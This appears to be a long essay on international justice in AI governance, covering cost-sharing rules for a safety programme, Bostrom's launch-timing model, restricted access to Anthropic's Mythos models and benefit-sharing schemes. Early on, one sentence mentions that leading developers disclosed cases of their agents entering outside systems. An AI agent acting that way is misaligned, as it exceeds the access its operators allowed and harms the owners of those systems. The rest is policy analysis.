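Two of Caney's objections to the contributor-pays principle are much weaker for AI than for climate change. Much of the dispute about climate costs concerns the past, but most of the risk from AI lies ahead. The people who create that risk are therefore alive, and the amount they pay can depend on what they do from now on. They also cannot plead ignorance because, according to Jose and Thomas, leading AI companies have warned the United Nations Security Council about the dangers their technology poses to humanity.

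The rule is also harder to apply to AI because risk has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet equally whoever emits it. Computing power is easy to count, but two companies can use the same number of chips with very different care. If each unit of A's computing carries half the risk of a unit of B's, A causes about 82% of the risk, not 90%, and should pay about $49bn of the $60bn instead of $54bn. Counting all computing would also charge A more for running safety tests. Exempting safety work would avoid this, but Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research.

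Dividing costs by the number of known accidents would be worse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases of their agents entering outside systems, so the United States would pay almost the entire bill. This method would also reward companies that did not disclose incidents.

Another difference is that frontier AI has very few sources. A small cut in emissions helps about equally wherever it happens, and stopping climate change requires nearly every country to change how it produces energy. For AI, the conduct of a few developers matters far more than how many countries contribute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, includes a case in which safety rules lower the leading country's risk but raise the world's, because a rival uses the delay to catch up. B's $6bn would therefore be worth much less to C than B's agreement not to race.

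### Dividing the $60bn

Under contributor-pays, the three countries can divide the costs by their shares of frontier computing, a rough measure of risk. Under beneficiary-pays, they can use their shares of AI gains. For ability-to-pay, suppose only income above $10,000 per person counts. That leaves $70,000 per person in A, $30,000 in B and nothing in C, so A pays 70% and B pays 30%.

| Rule | A | B | C |
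|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor-pays | $54bn | $6bn | $0 |
| Beneficiary-pays | $48bn | $10.8bn | $1.2bn |
| Ability-to-pay | $42bn | $18bn | $0 |
| Equal shares per head | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |

Under each of the first three rules, A pays most of the cost and C pays little or none. B has the most reason to care which of them the countries choose, because it would pay 3.3% of its AI gains under contributor-pays and 10% under ability-to-pay.

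Equal shares would take all of C's AI gains and make its people pay A and B to stop endangering them, like the people downstream who receive a bill from the factory. One might still argue that, if the programme protects every life equally, C should pay a third because a third of the people it protects live there. But this argument confuses relief from a danger with a benefit from AI.

A threshold based on national averages also exempts C's rich. Suppose one million people in C earn $30,000 each. Their combined income above the threshold is $20bn. If that income counted too, C would pay about $120m, and its government could raise the money without charging poor people.

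The rules can also be combined, with different rules for different parts of the programme. Suppose $45bn goes on making new frontier models safe, and $15bn on protecting hospitals and banks against older models that anyone can download. Contributor-pays suits the first part, and under it A would pay $40.5bn and B $4.5bn. For the second part, it may be impossible to say who caused the risk, so the states would contribute by ability to pay, with A paying $10.5bn and B $4.5bn. In total, A would pay $51bn, B $9bn and C nothing. This follows Caney's approach of starting with those who cause the harm and asking the better-off to cover the rest, and it seems fairer than any single rule.

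### What statists and cosmopolitans can each accept

Statists can accept contributor-pays without changing their view, because the duty not to endanger foreigners does not depend on a shared state. They can also accept beneficiary-pays as a fair bargain among the users of a common service. Ability-to-pay is harder for them to accept, since it requires B to pay more just because it is rich. But most of them would exempt C for other reasons, such as Rawls's duty of assistance or Nagel's concern with severe need.

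Cosmopolitans find ability-to-pay more natural, because taxes inside a state usually depend on income. They can also accept contributor-pays, because it gives developers a reason to be careful. A worldwide difference principle would not directly favor either rule over the other, because C pays nothing under both. Cosmopolitans have more trouble with beneficiary-pays, because it takes $12 a year from people who live on $2,000.

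The two sides therefore disagree much less about costs than about benefits. The choice among the three cost rules makes a difference to C of at most $1.2bn a year, whereas C's share of the benefits might be $5bn a year under Nagel's humanitarian duty and $245bn under a worldwide difference principle. One reason is that both sides recognise a duty not to harm but dispute whether A owes C any share of its profits. The other is that the countries that create most of the risk also happen to receive most of the gains and have most of the money, so all three rules assign most of the costs to them.

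The agreement breaks down when those facts are not all true of the same country. Country D, for example, is as rich as A but has only $100bn of AI gains and no frontier computing. If D joins the programme, it owes nothing under contributor-pays, about $5.5bn under beneficiary-pays and $24.7bn, the same as A, under ability-to-pay. Many rich countries, including Australia, are in roughly this position. A statist would say that D is being asked to pay for a danger that A creates, which is a good objection to using ability-to-pay alone. A cosmopolitan can reply that D should at least help pay for risks that nobody can trace, and for C's share of any costs.

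C's exemption may also last longer on the cosmopolitan view than on Rawls's. Rawls could allow C to be billed $1.2bn once the duty of assistance had ended, whereas a cosmopolitan would keep exempting C for as long as its people were much poorer than everyone else.

### China as a developer state

B has a similar share of computing power to China, but B's people are much richer. *The Middle-Income Kingdom* (Ó Laoghaire, 2024) describes China as a superpower with only middling wealth per person. China's income per person, adjusted for local prices, is about a quarter of the United States', and it ranks 79th on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

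Suppose B is more like China, with the same total income but 400 million people instead of 100 million, so its average income is $10,000. Under contributor-pays, B still owes $6bn. Under ability-to-pay, B owes nothing because its average income is no longer above the threshold, and A pays the full $60bn. It would be very strange to exempt a country that has half of A's economy and builds frontier AI.

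Using individual incomes instead of the national average makes a large difference to B's share. If 100 million people in B earn $25,000 each and the other 300 million earn $5,000 each, the richer group has $1,500bn of income above the threshold. B's share is then about $10.6bn, which its government could collect from the people who can afford it.

Ó Laoghaire objects to dividing the world into developed states with duties and developing states with claims, and instead divides states by how securely they can provide a minimally decent standard of justice at home. The richest can do so securely, the poorest cannot do so at all, and developing states such as China are in between. In his view, duties should increase with this capacity, so the better-off developing states owe a good deal to the poorest ones. This supports asking less of B than of A, but not exempting B.

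China has long insisted on its status as a developing country, although in September 2025 it said it would no longer seek new special treatment in WTO negotiations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, identifies different levels of development as an obstacle to cooperation on AI. It calls for a system centred on the United Nations in which each party's responsibilities are clear.

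A country with a lower income has a good reason to pay less towards protecting other countries' hospitals, but a weaker reason to spend less on making its own models safe, just as a driver with little money still needs working brakes. Due diligence allows for what a state can afford, but a country whose companies can spend $6.4bn on a single data centre can afford to test the models they train there.

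## Safety measures that delay AI or withhold it from other countries

States can argue over who pays the $60bn for the joint safety programme because the spending is recorded in someone's accounts. But A can also make AI safer by releasing it later or withholding it from C. C's people then miss out on benefits, and this loss isn't recorded in any budget.

### What a pause costs in each country

Suppose A and B hold back a new medical AI system for a year while they test it. The system would have raised every country's AI gains by half, so the delay costs A $400bn, B $90bn and C $10bn. A loses the most money, but A and C each lose 5% of their ordinary income, and people in C, who live on $2,000 a year, have much less to fall back on.

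C loses the most if we count lives instead. Suppose the system would prevent 5,000 deaths in A during that year, 10,000 in B and 50,000 in C, where doctors are scarcest. The testing lowers by 0.3 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would kill a tenth of every country's people, which saves an expected 30,000 lives in each country.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths because the system comes late | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 |
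| Deaths that testing prevents, on average | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Net lives saved | +25,000 | +20,000 | −20,000 | +25,000 |

The pause saves lives overall, but C would be better off without it. A and B could compensate C cheaply. If vaccines and basic clinics can save a life in C for $5,000, preventing 20,000 deaths costs $100m, a tiny fraction of the $490bn that A and B give up. Many of the people saved would not be the patients who missed the new system, so this compensates C as a country better than it compensates those patients. C's loss from the pause might also be smaller than the table suggests. If C's clinics would need the year to get electricity anyway, the delay would do them no harm.

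### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. The analysis leaves out future generations, so anyone who thinks human extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent future lives will want much more caution than Bostrom recommends.

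In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

1,400(1 − *x*) > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

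The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting is often better than either, because safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. But some people die during the wait. If *p* is the risk at the start, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m* the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *n* the rate after it (1/1,400), the best time to wait is

(1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)].

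If the amount in square brackets is below 1, people should want the launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

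The optimal delay in deploying AI is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless when research is very slow, unless the risk is very high, and it soon becomes unnecessary when research is very fast. The optimal delay is also longer if people care less about the distant future, because a thousand extra years of life are then worth less to them.

In a more realistic version, safety research goes fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before full use, typically for some months or a few years. If good tests are available, the length of the pause can depend on their results.

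### The old, the ill and the poor

People with fewer years left to live have more reason to hurry. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by Bostrom's formula a person with 60 years left should want to wait 12.7 years, a person with 40 years left 9.4 years, and a person with 10 years left about four months.

Poverty has a similar effect, because a successful launch would improve a poor person's life more. If people discount future years by 3% a year, someone whose life would become twice as good should want to wait 6.7 years at the same risk, but only 4.1 years if it would become ten times as good.

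Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worse-off favours launching advanced AI earlier. The younger populations of poor countries weaken this effect, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. One could object that what matters is reaching about 70, so the young have the most to lose from a risky launch and it should come later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely, and a successful launch might change that.

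The argument from poverty has a larger gap. Bostrom assumes in his model that success helps everyone equally, setting aside the possibility that the leading country's citizens would gain more. But the worse-off have a reason to want speed only if they can count on receiving the benefits. Suppose the risk is 50%, and success would give A's people 1,400 years but raise life expectancy in C only from 40 to 60, because treatments arrive late. Launching then gives A's people 700 years on average and C's people 30, which is ten fewer than they have now.

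C also has as many lives to lose in a catastrophe as A does. Income is a poor measure of that loss, because it would count C's as a fortieth of A's. C has no frontier computing, so it cannot reduce the risk by being careful itself. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes growing agreement among major powers about four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It adds that India and many poorer countries focus on who can use frontier models. These countries have good reason to care about both the dangers and access to the models.

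In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. According to the model, Haggstrom, at 58, should be in more of a hurry than most people, so the dispute is evidently not just between old and young. People also disagree about how high the risk is and whether waiting would reduce it.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. A permanent ban would be particularly hard on C, since A's people are already rich without the new system. A leading developer that uses its lead to do more testing avoids many of these dangers because its pause ends when a rival catches up, but this also limits how long it can pause.

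### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

A delay ends for everyone at about the same time, whereas withholding a system lets some countries use it while others cannot. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which defenders can repair and attackers can exploit. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), nobody had yet built safeguards precise enough for a general release. The company therefore gave the model to about 50 partners so they could repair important software first.

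Most of the partners were American companies. Britain was the only state besides the United States with access, according to *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos*, an April 2026 article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without getting access. China and Russia had said nothing in public.

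Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies that spoke to Politico, only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency could not test Claude Mythos itself, and its head, Claudia Plattner, saw this as a question of national and European sovereignty. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a bottleneck in access to this power.

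On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos Preview. Ten days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and a more restricted version called Fable 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Some early users, including Cisco, kept access to Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without it (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

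India had joined the programme only weeks before. A senior official said the government would raise the matter through diplomats, according to *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026). African governments learned of the order from the news, and the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* points out that they had no warning and no way to appeal. Building data centres in Africa would not fully protect them, because American export law generally applies to the company and the technology wherever the servers are.

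Washington lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them, according to DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. ENISA later received Mythos 5 for defensive work, about three months late and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's institute did not get version 5.1 for testing before release, although similar American bodies did. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

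### Controls on chips and technology

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Later rules covered more chips and more countries, including Lebanon, Libya and Syria, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*. An even broader rule would have limited exports to all but 18 countries, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

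A government can restrict models instead of chips. Suppose B let foreigners use its best models through a website but forbade its companies to install them on computers abroad. C could use the models but not run its own copies, so B could cut it off later.

### Refusing to supply and stopping others from supplying

Anthropic's choice of partners in April and the US government's order in June both left foreign users without a model. The order needs a stronger justification because it overrode an agreement between a company and customers it wanted to serve, whereas Anthropic only declined to share something it had made. State A would need an even stronger justification to stop state B's companies from selling to state C, since A has no general authority over either. American chip rules already apply to some chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

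The reason for withholding matters too. Statists and cosmopolitans would probably judge the main cases as follows:

| | For safety | For competitive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to supply C | Both can accept this | Statists can usually accept this; cosmopolitans cannot if it leaves C's people needlessly poor |
| A stops others from supplying C | Both can accept this if the danger is serious and no milder measure would work | Nagel might accept this within limits; Rawls and cosmopolitans would object |

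Nagel lets governments pursue their own citizens' interests as long as they harm nobody and relieve severe need. He could therefore accept A's decision to keep a profitable model at home, but not a decision that left C's hospitals without essential medicine. Rawls would object to a ban that worked like a cartel, because the peoples in his theory agree to trade only on fair terms.

Cosmopolitans hold that a safety rule must give the people it excludes the same weight as everyone else. Anthropic's choice of partners partly meets this test. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and repairs to widely used software protect users in every country. But a power company in C with five million customers would rank low by number of people affected, even if its failure would close every hospital in the region.

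The Cairo Review also draws on the philosopher Aaron James, who argues that trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. On this view, strict patent rules can be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones. Similarly, country A might have good reasons to keep chips from country B, a rival with a large army, but a rule broad enough to stop smuggling through country C could be unfair to C, because it would also deny chips to C's universities. A could meet this objection by giving those universities computing time on servers that A monitors.

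### Telling safety from competition

Governments rarely admit that they are restricting a technology to protect their own companies. One way to test whether A is withholding a model for safety is to ask what A would do if C offered to remove the danger, for example by admitting inspectors and using the model only on A's servers. If A still refused, safety would be a poor explanation for the restriction.

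By this standard, the order of June 2026 is hard to defend on the public evidence. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order excluded people by nationality, although an American criminal could use such a method as easily as a foreign criminal could. Anthropic also said that other public models could find the same flaws, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but its letter gave no details. Because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous, the offer to allow H200 sales for a share of the revenue raises a similar doubt about the chip controls.

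A restriction can also serve both competition and safety. A may argue that a lead over B gives it time to test its systems, whereas a close race would push both to hurry. This is reasonable if A spends the time on testing. If A instead uses a 12-month lead to release an even stronger model early, the restriction has made nobody safer. The argument also barely applies to C, which isn't in the race.

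A safety restriction must also work. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, and foreign customers often got deliberately weakened products. The controls failed once strong encryption was freely available elsewhere. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that AI may be easier to control because companies usually provide frontier models as an online service and running one takes a great deal of hardware. But open models are improving, and Anthropic itself expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. This supports giving defenders a short head start much more than it supports permanently excluding other countries.

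### Compensation for lost access

Suppose a ban on selling a certain model to country C makes every country safer. C gives up the model, and the others share the safety. Arguably, they owe C the model's benefits in another form, much as a government that floods a farmer's field to save a town should pay the farmer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised such compensation. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a low price that excluded research costs. These explosions proved to have little practical use, so the promise cost the nuclear powers almost nothing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines sharing AI's income and technology with keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

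The amount A owes C depends on what C would otherwise have had. Suppose the model would be worth $5bn a year to C, and B would sell it for $3bn. If A prevents the sale, C loses the $2bn difference. If the ban also saves C $0.5bn in expected damage, its net loss is $1.5bn. But if only A has the model and declines to sell it, C is no poorer than before the model was built. A statist can then say that A owes nothing, while a cosmopolitan would compare C's position with a fair share of the gains.

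The main objection to compensating C is that nobody has a right to a dangerous capability. A government that forbids people to own bombs does not compensate those who wanted them. This is correct for dangerous uses, and it reduces the compensation owed. If $1bn of the model's value to C came from breaking into its neighbours' computers, that part should not count, and C's net loss falls from $1.5bn to $0.5bn. But the rest of the value comes from uses like medicine and software repair, which are harmless in themselves. C loses them only because nobody can yet separate them from the dangerous ones.

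The objection also applies to A. If nobody has a right to the capability, A needs a reason for keeping it beyond having built it. It may have one, such as better security or a need to repair the world's software before criminals get similar tools. If A used the model to spy on C, it could not credibly tell C that the capability was too dangerous for any state to claim. If A locked the model away from everyone, including its own companies, C would have no more reason to complain than anyone else.

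If the real purpose of A's ban is to protect its own companies, A should lift the ban rather than compensate C, unless C freely prefers the money. Cosmopolitans must also avoid counting the same claim twice. If C already received $245bn a year under a worldwide difference principle, a further $1.5bn for the lost model would need a separate justification.

### Protection for those without access

C has a stronger claim to protection than to compensation, because a claim to protection does not depend on a right to the model or to A's profits. A's companies have built a tool that can find weaknesses in C's hospital software, and similar tools will soon reach people with worse intentions. Even Nagel accepts a duty not to endanger foreigners. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports the view of Neehar Pathare, the head of an Indian cybersecurity firm, that the June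 order created a dangerous "asymmetry of defence" and that Indian companies would now take weeks instead of hours to repair flaws. Pathare's firm sells security services and so has a stake, but the concern is reasonable.

Countries without the model still get some protection when others use it to find and fix software flaws. By early June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a repair to a common operating system protects C's computers as well as A's. But C must install the repair quickly, because publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw was. And nobody with the model will look for flaws in a tax system that only C uses.

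A can provide this protection without handing over the model. An approved team could examine C's tax system and hospital networks, send C the repairs and help its staff install them. C would have to trust the team with a list of its weaknesses, so it should be able to choose a team from B or an international body. ENISA's access for defensive use goes further by letting the agency test systems itself. If A refuses both arrangements, it leaves C exposed to a danger that A's companies helped create.

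## Ways of sharing the benefits

Repairing C's hospital software makes C safer, but C's people still gain only $20bn a year from AI while A's gain $800bn. Deliberate efforts to spread AI's gains to other countries are usually called benefit-sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three forms: sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money.

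A broad definition of benefit-sharing includes any effort to speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits, whatever the motive. An American subsidy meant to win customers from Chinese companies would qualify. Adan and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains under safe conditions. Their framework also covers what poorer countries need before they can use what they receive. The broad definition is better for describing what states do and the narrow one for judging it, because a subsidy can help C a good deal without giving C what it is owed.

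To compare the three forms, suppose A and B set aside $10bn a year for C. That is about 1% of their combined AI gains and $100 for each person in C.

### Resources for building AI

The resources are computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. A and B could spend the $10bn on a shared computing centre, much as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or they could pay the cloud bills of C's universities and start-ups. Cloud computing is quicker to arrange and easier to adjust, but A can switch it off. Chips in C's own data centre are harder to take back, but they need reliable electricity, and A's government may block their export.

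Each resource is worth little without the others. If C has only enough engineers to use $4bn of computing, the other $6bn goes to waste, and C would do better to spend some of it on training. But trained people may emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If C trained engineers who then found no work at home, much of the benefit would go to A.

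Data is often cheaper to share. For instance, Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere, collected data in dozens of underrepresented languages. Under a "data trust", C could license such data to AI companies and receive part of their revenue.

Sharing chips with C leaves fewer for the leading developers. If those developers would have used them to make a medical advance that soon reached everyone, the delay could hurt C too. The main risk of sharing is that someone uses the computing power to build something harmful. Cloud providers can reduce this risk by checking what kind of work their customers run, but the checks also let a foreign company monitor C's research.

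This form of sharing addresses the republican concern with domination, since a country with its own engineers and computers can more easily refuse a supplier's terms. It also fits Rawls's duty of assistance if C needs those engineers to keep its courts and tax office running. But it helps the poor slowly, because programmers and business owners benefit first.

### Access to finished systems

A and B could instead help C's people use AI that already exists. Companies can publish models for anyone to download, governments can subsidise particular users, or sellers can charge less in poor countries.

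In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. According to Dennis and colleagues, this was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. In C it would be 12% of the average income. Charging less in C could also be more profitable. Suppose each subscriber costs the company $1 a month to serve. If 100,000 people in C subscribe at $20, the company makes $1.9m a month, and if two million subscribe at $3, it makes $4m. But customers in A might disguise their location to get the lower price, and if about 124,000 of them did so, the gain would disappear. OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India in August 2025, so at least one developer thinks the risk is worth taking.

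Subsidies can help people who could not afford any price at which a seller would profit. Donors already buy vaccines for poor countries through the alliance Gavi. Subsidies for AI have been tiny by comparison. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8m to help other countries buy American AI.

People also lack access when a product's owner keeps it scarce. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), Buchanan, Cole and Keohane worried that people without an important technology could be excluded from much of social life or dominated by those who have it. They proposed an international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would reward companies for spreading valuable innovations, for example with prizes or longer patents. As a last resort, it could license other producers to make a product that was spreading too slowly, and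 compensate the patent holder.

This would work better for drugs than for AI. A factory with a licence can copy a pill, but a licence to copy a model is useless without the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the chips to run it. The institute would need a further power, such as the power to order the company to serve C's clinics at a regulated price.

Sharing access to a model costs little once the model exists, but it can spread dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Narrow tools for farming or diagnosis carry less risk. Sharing access fits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim that everyone should benefit materially from advanced technology. It does not satisfy republican theories of justice, which oppose domination, if the state providing the service can withdraw it at will.

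### Money

Money is the most flexible form of benefit, because a recipient state can use it to buy computing, subscriptions or mosquito nets. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or companies could pay into an international fund.

The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. If A and B did this, counting their AI gains as income, and sent all of it to C, they would pay about $91bn a year, just enough to cover the $90bn assumed necessary to bring everyone in C up to a threshold of basic capabilities. This would require no new institution, but most donors have not kept their promise to give this much. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the target, according to Dennis and colleagues.

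A public fund could also hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends. Suppose A's companies are worth $10,000bn and pay out all of their $400bn annual profit. A 5% stake would bring in $20bn a year. If profits doubled, so would the payments, without any new negotiation. This gives C's people some insurance, since AI companies may do best in the years when C's workers lose most. But buying the stake at the market price would cost $500bn. The real transfer would come from whoever bears that cost, whether taxpayers in A and B or shareholders who give up part of their companies.

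Cash carries little risk of spreading dangerous AI. But officials can steal it, and donors who bypass the government by paying people directly take over decisions that C's citizens might want to make together. Principles that compare incomes, such as a worldwide difference principle, favour cash because it changes incomes most directly.

### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise now to give away part of any extremely large profits they make later. The share would rise with a company's profits as a fraction of the world economy, in brackets like those of an income tax:

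| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns profits of $5,000bn in a world economy of $268,000bn. It owes nothing on the first $268bn, 1% of the next $2,412bn (about $24bn) and 20% of the remaining $2,320bn ($464bn). The total is about $488bn, or just under 10% of its profits.

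The schedule applies to each company separately, so the total owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. In the three-country example, world income including AI gains is $13,200bn. If a single company in A makes the whole $400bn of profit, it owes about $55bn. If four companies make $100bn each, none reaches the 20% bracket, and together they owe only about $3.5bn, although C's needs are the same.

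A company gives up little by promising early to share very large profits, because it will probably never earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of owing $488bn every year from 2060. Using a discount rate of 10%, they value the promise at about $650m, which is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their assumptions should give a figure nearer $1.1bn, but that is still tiny compared with $488bn a year.

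American company directors must act in the company's interests, and giving away hundreds of billions looks like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100m. The options eventually brought him over $5.3bn, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody could have counted on that outcome in 2005.

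O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing these profits may be better overall than a windfall clause, but point out that governments usually spend tax revenue at home, while a clause could send money abroad. A clause also needs only a company's consent, not a political majority. But relying on consent is a weakness too, because a company that refuses to sign can offer investors higher returns.

Enforcement is harder, partly because a company can hide profits, move them or reinvest them before they reach a threshold. The post *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that English law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise. Courts usually compensate claimants for their losses, and it is unclear who could claim a loss if the money was meant for humanity in general.

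The clause remains a proposal. The closest arrangement was OpenAI's 2019 structure, which capped investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, some of which are held by its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation. Shares can pay out even when profits are too low to have reached the cap, but the capped structure could have provided far more if profits became extreme. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* describes a programme that supports, among other things, new ways of sharing AI's gains, but this does not give anyone in C a claim to them.

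### The Windfall Trust and a global dividend

A windfall clause collects money but doesn't specify who receives it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* outlined a fund in which everyone born on earth would own a share. The fund would pay the poorest first and gradually build up an income floor for everyone.

The order of payment greatly affects how much each person receives. If the $55bn from the single company were divided equally among all 300 million people in the example, each would receive about $183 a year. If it went to C first, each person there would receive about $550, more than a quarter of their ordinary income.

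In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova develops the idea into a global dividend and presents it as an entitlement, because AI is built on public data and shared knowledge. She compares two existing schemes. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but the state can cut it in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. On a republican view of freedom, this legal protection may matter more than the amounts, because people with a protected right do not depend on a government's goodwill.

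People can also lose such a right by selling it. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and did not know what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. A dividend that people cannot sell in advance would avoid this.

Yelizarova thinks the original windfall clause is probably no longer sufficient. She suggests public shareholdings, taxes on AI profits, and payments from companies that replace many of their workers with AI. But a government would have to buy shares before it knew which companies would succeed, and a majority in the country collecting the tax would have to agree to send the revenue abroad.

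The Windfall Trust itself now does something more modest than run a fund in which everyone owns a share. The Future of Life Institute was turning it into a separate non-profit in late 2024. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. Its work covers job losses, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue, according to IACC's *Adrian Brown*. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers policymakers a starting point for their own plans. Working with governments first may be sensible, since only they can levy the taxes a large dividend would need.

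### The proposed UN fund

A United Nations advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024. Governments then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for voluntary ways to pay for building AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). In response, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) proposes a fund with an initial $1bn to $3bn.

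The programme would start with the countries that have the least, where power and internet connections are unreliable and few people know how to work with AI. Over two to four years, it would give them a basic level of skills, computing, data and reusable models, and help them write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess the projects.

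The fund would have clear goals and close once it had met them, which makes it closer to Rawls's duty of assistance than to any principle of equality. The fund is also much smaller than the $30bn a year that C needed for its institutions. The report counts 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa that recent funding announcements might not cover. If only these countries shared $3bn equally, each would get $62.5m, or about $21m a year over three years.

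Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Large technology platforms might also donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. At the higher rate, $6,000bn of transactions would raise $3bn. This follows the example of a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5bn for global health since 2006. Another option is to sell bonds backed by donors' future pledges, as Gavi did to pay for vaccines early. Lenders could also cancel a country's debts if it spent the same amount on AI. This would help C's budget less than it seems to, because C could not spend the money on other needs, such as schools.

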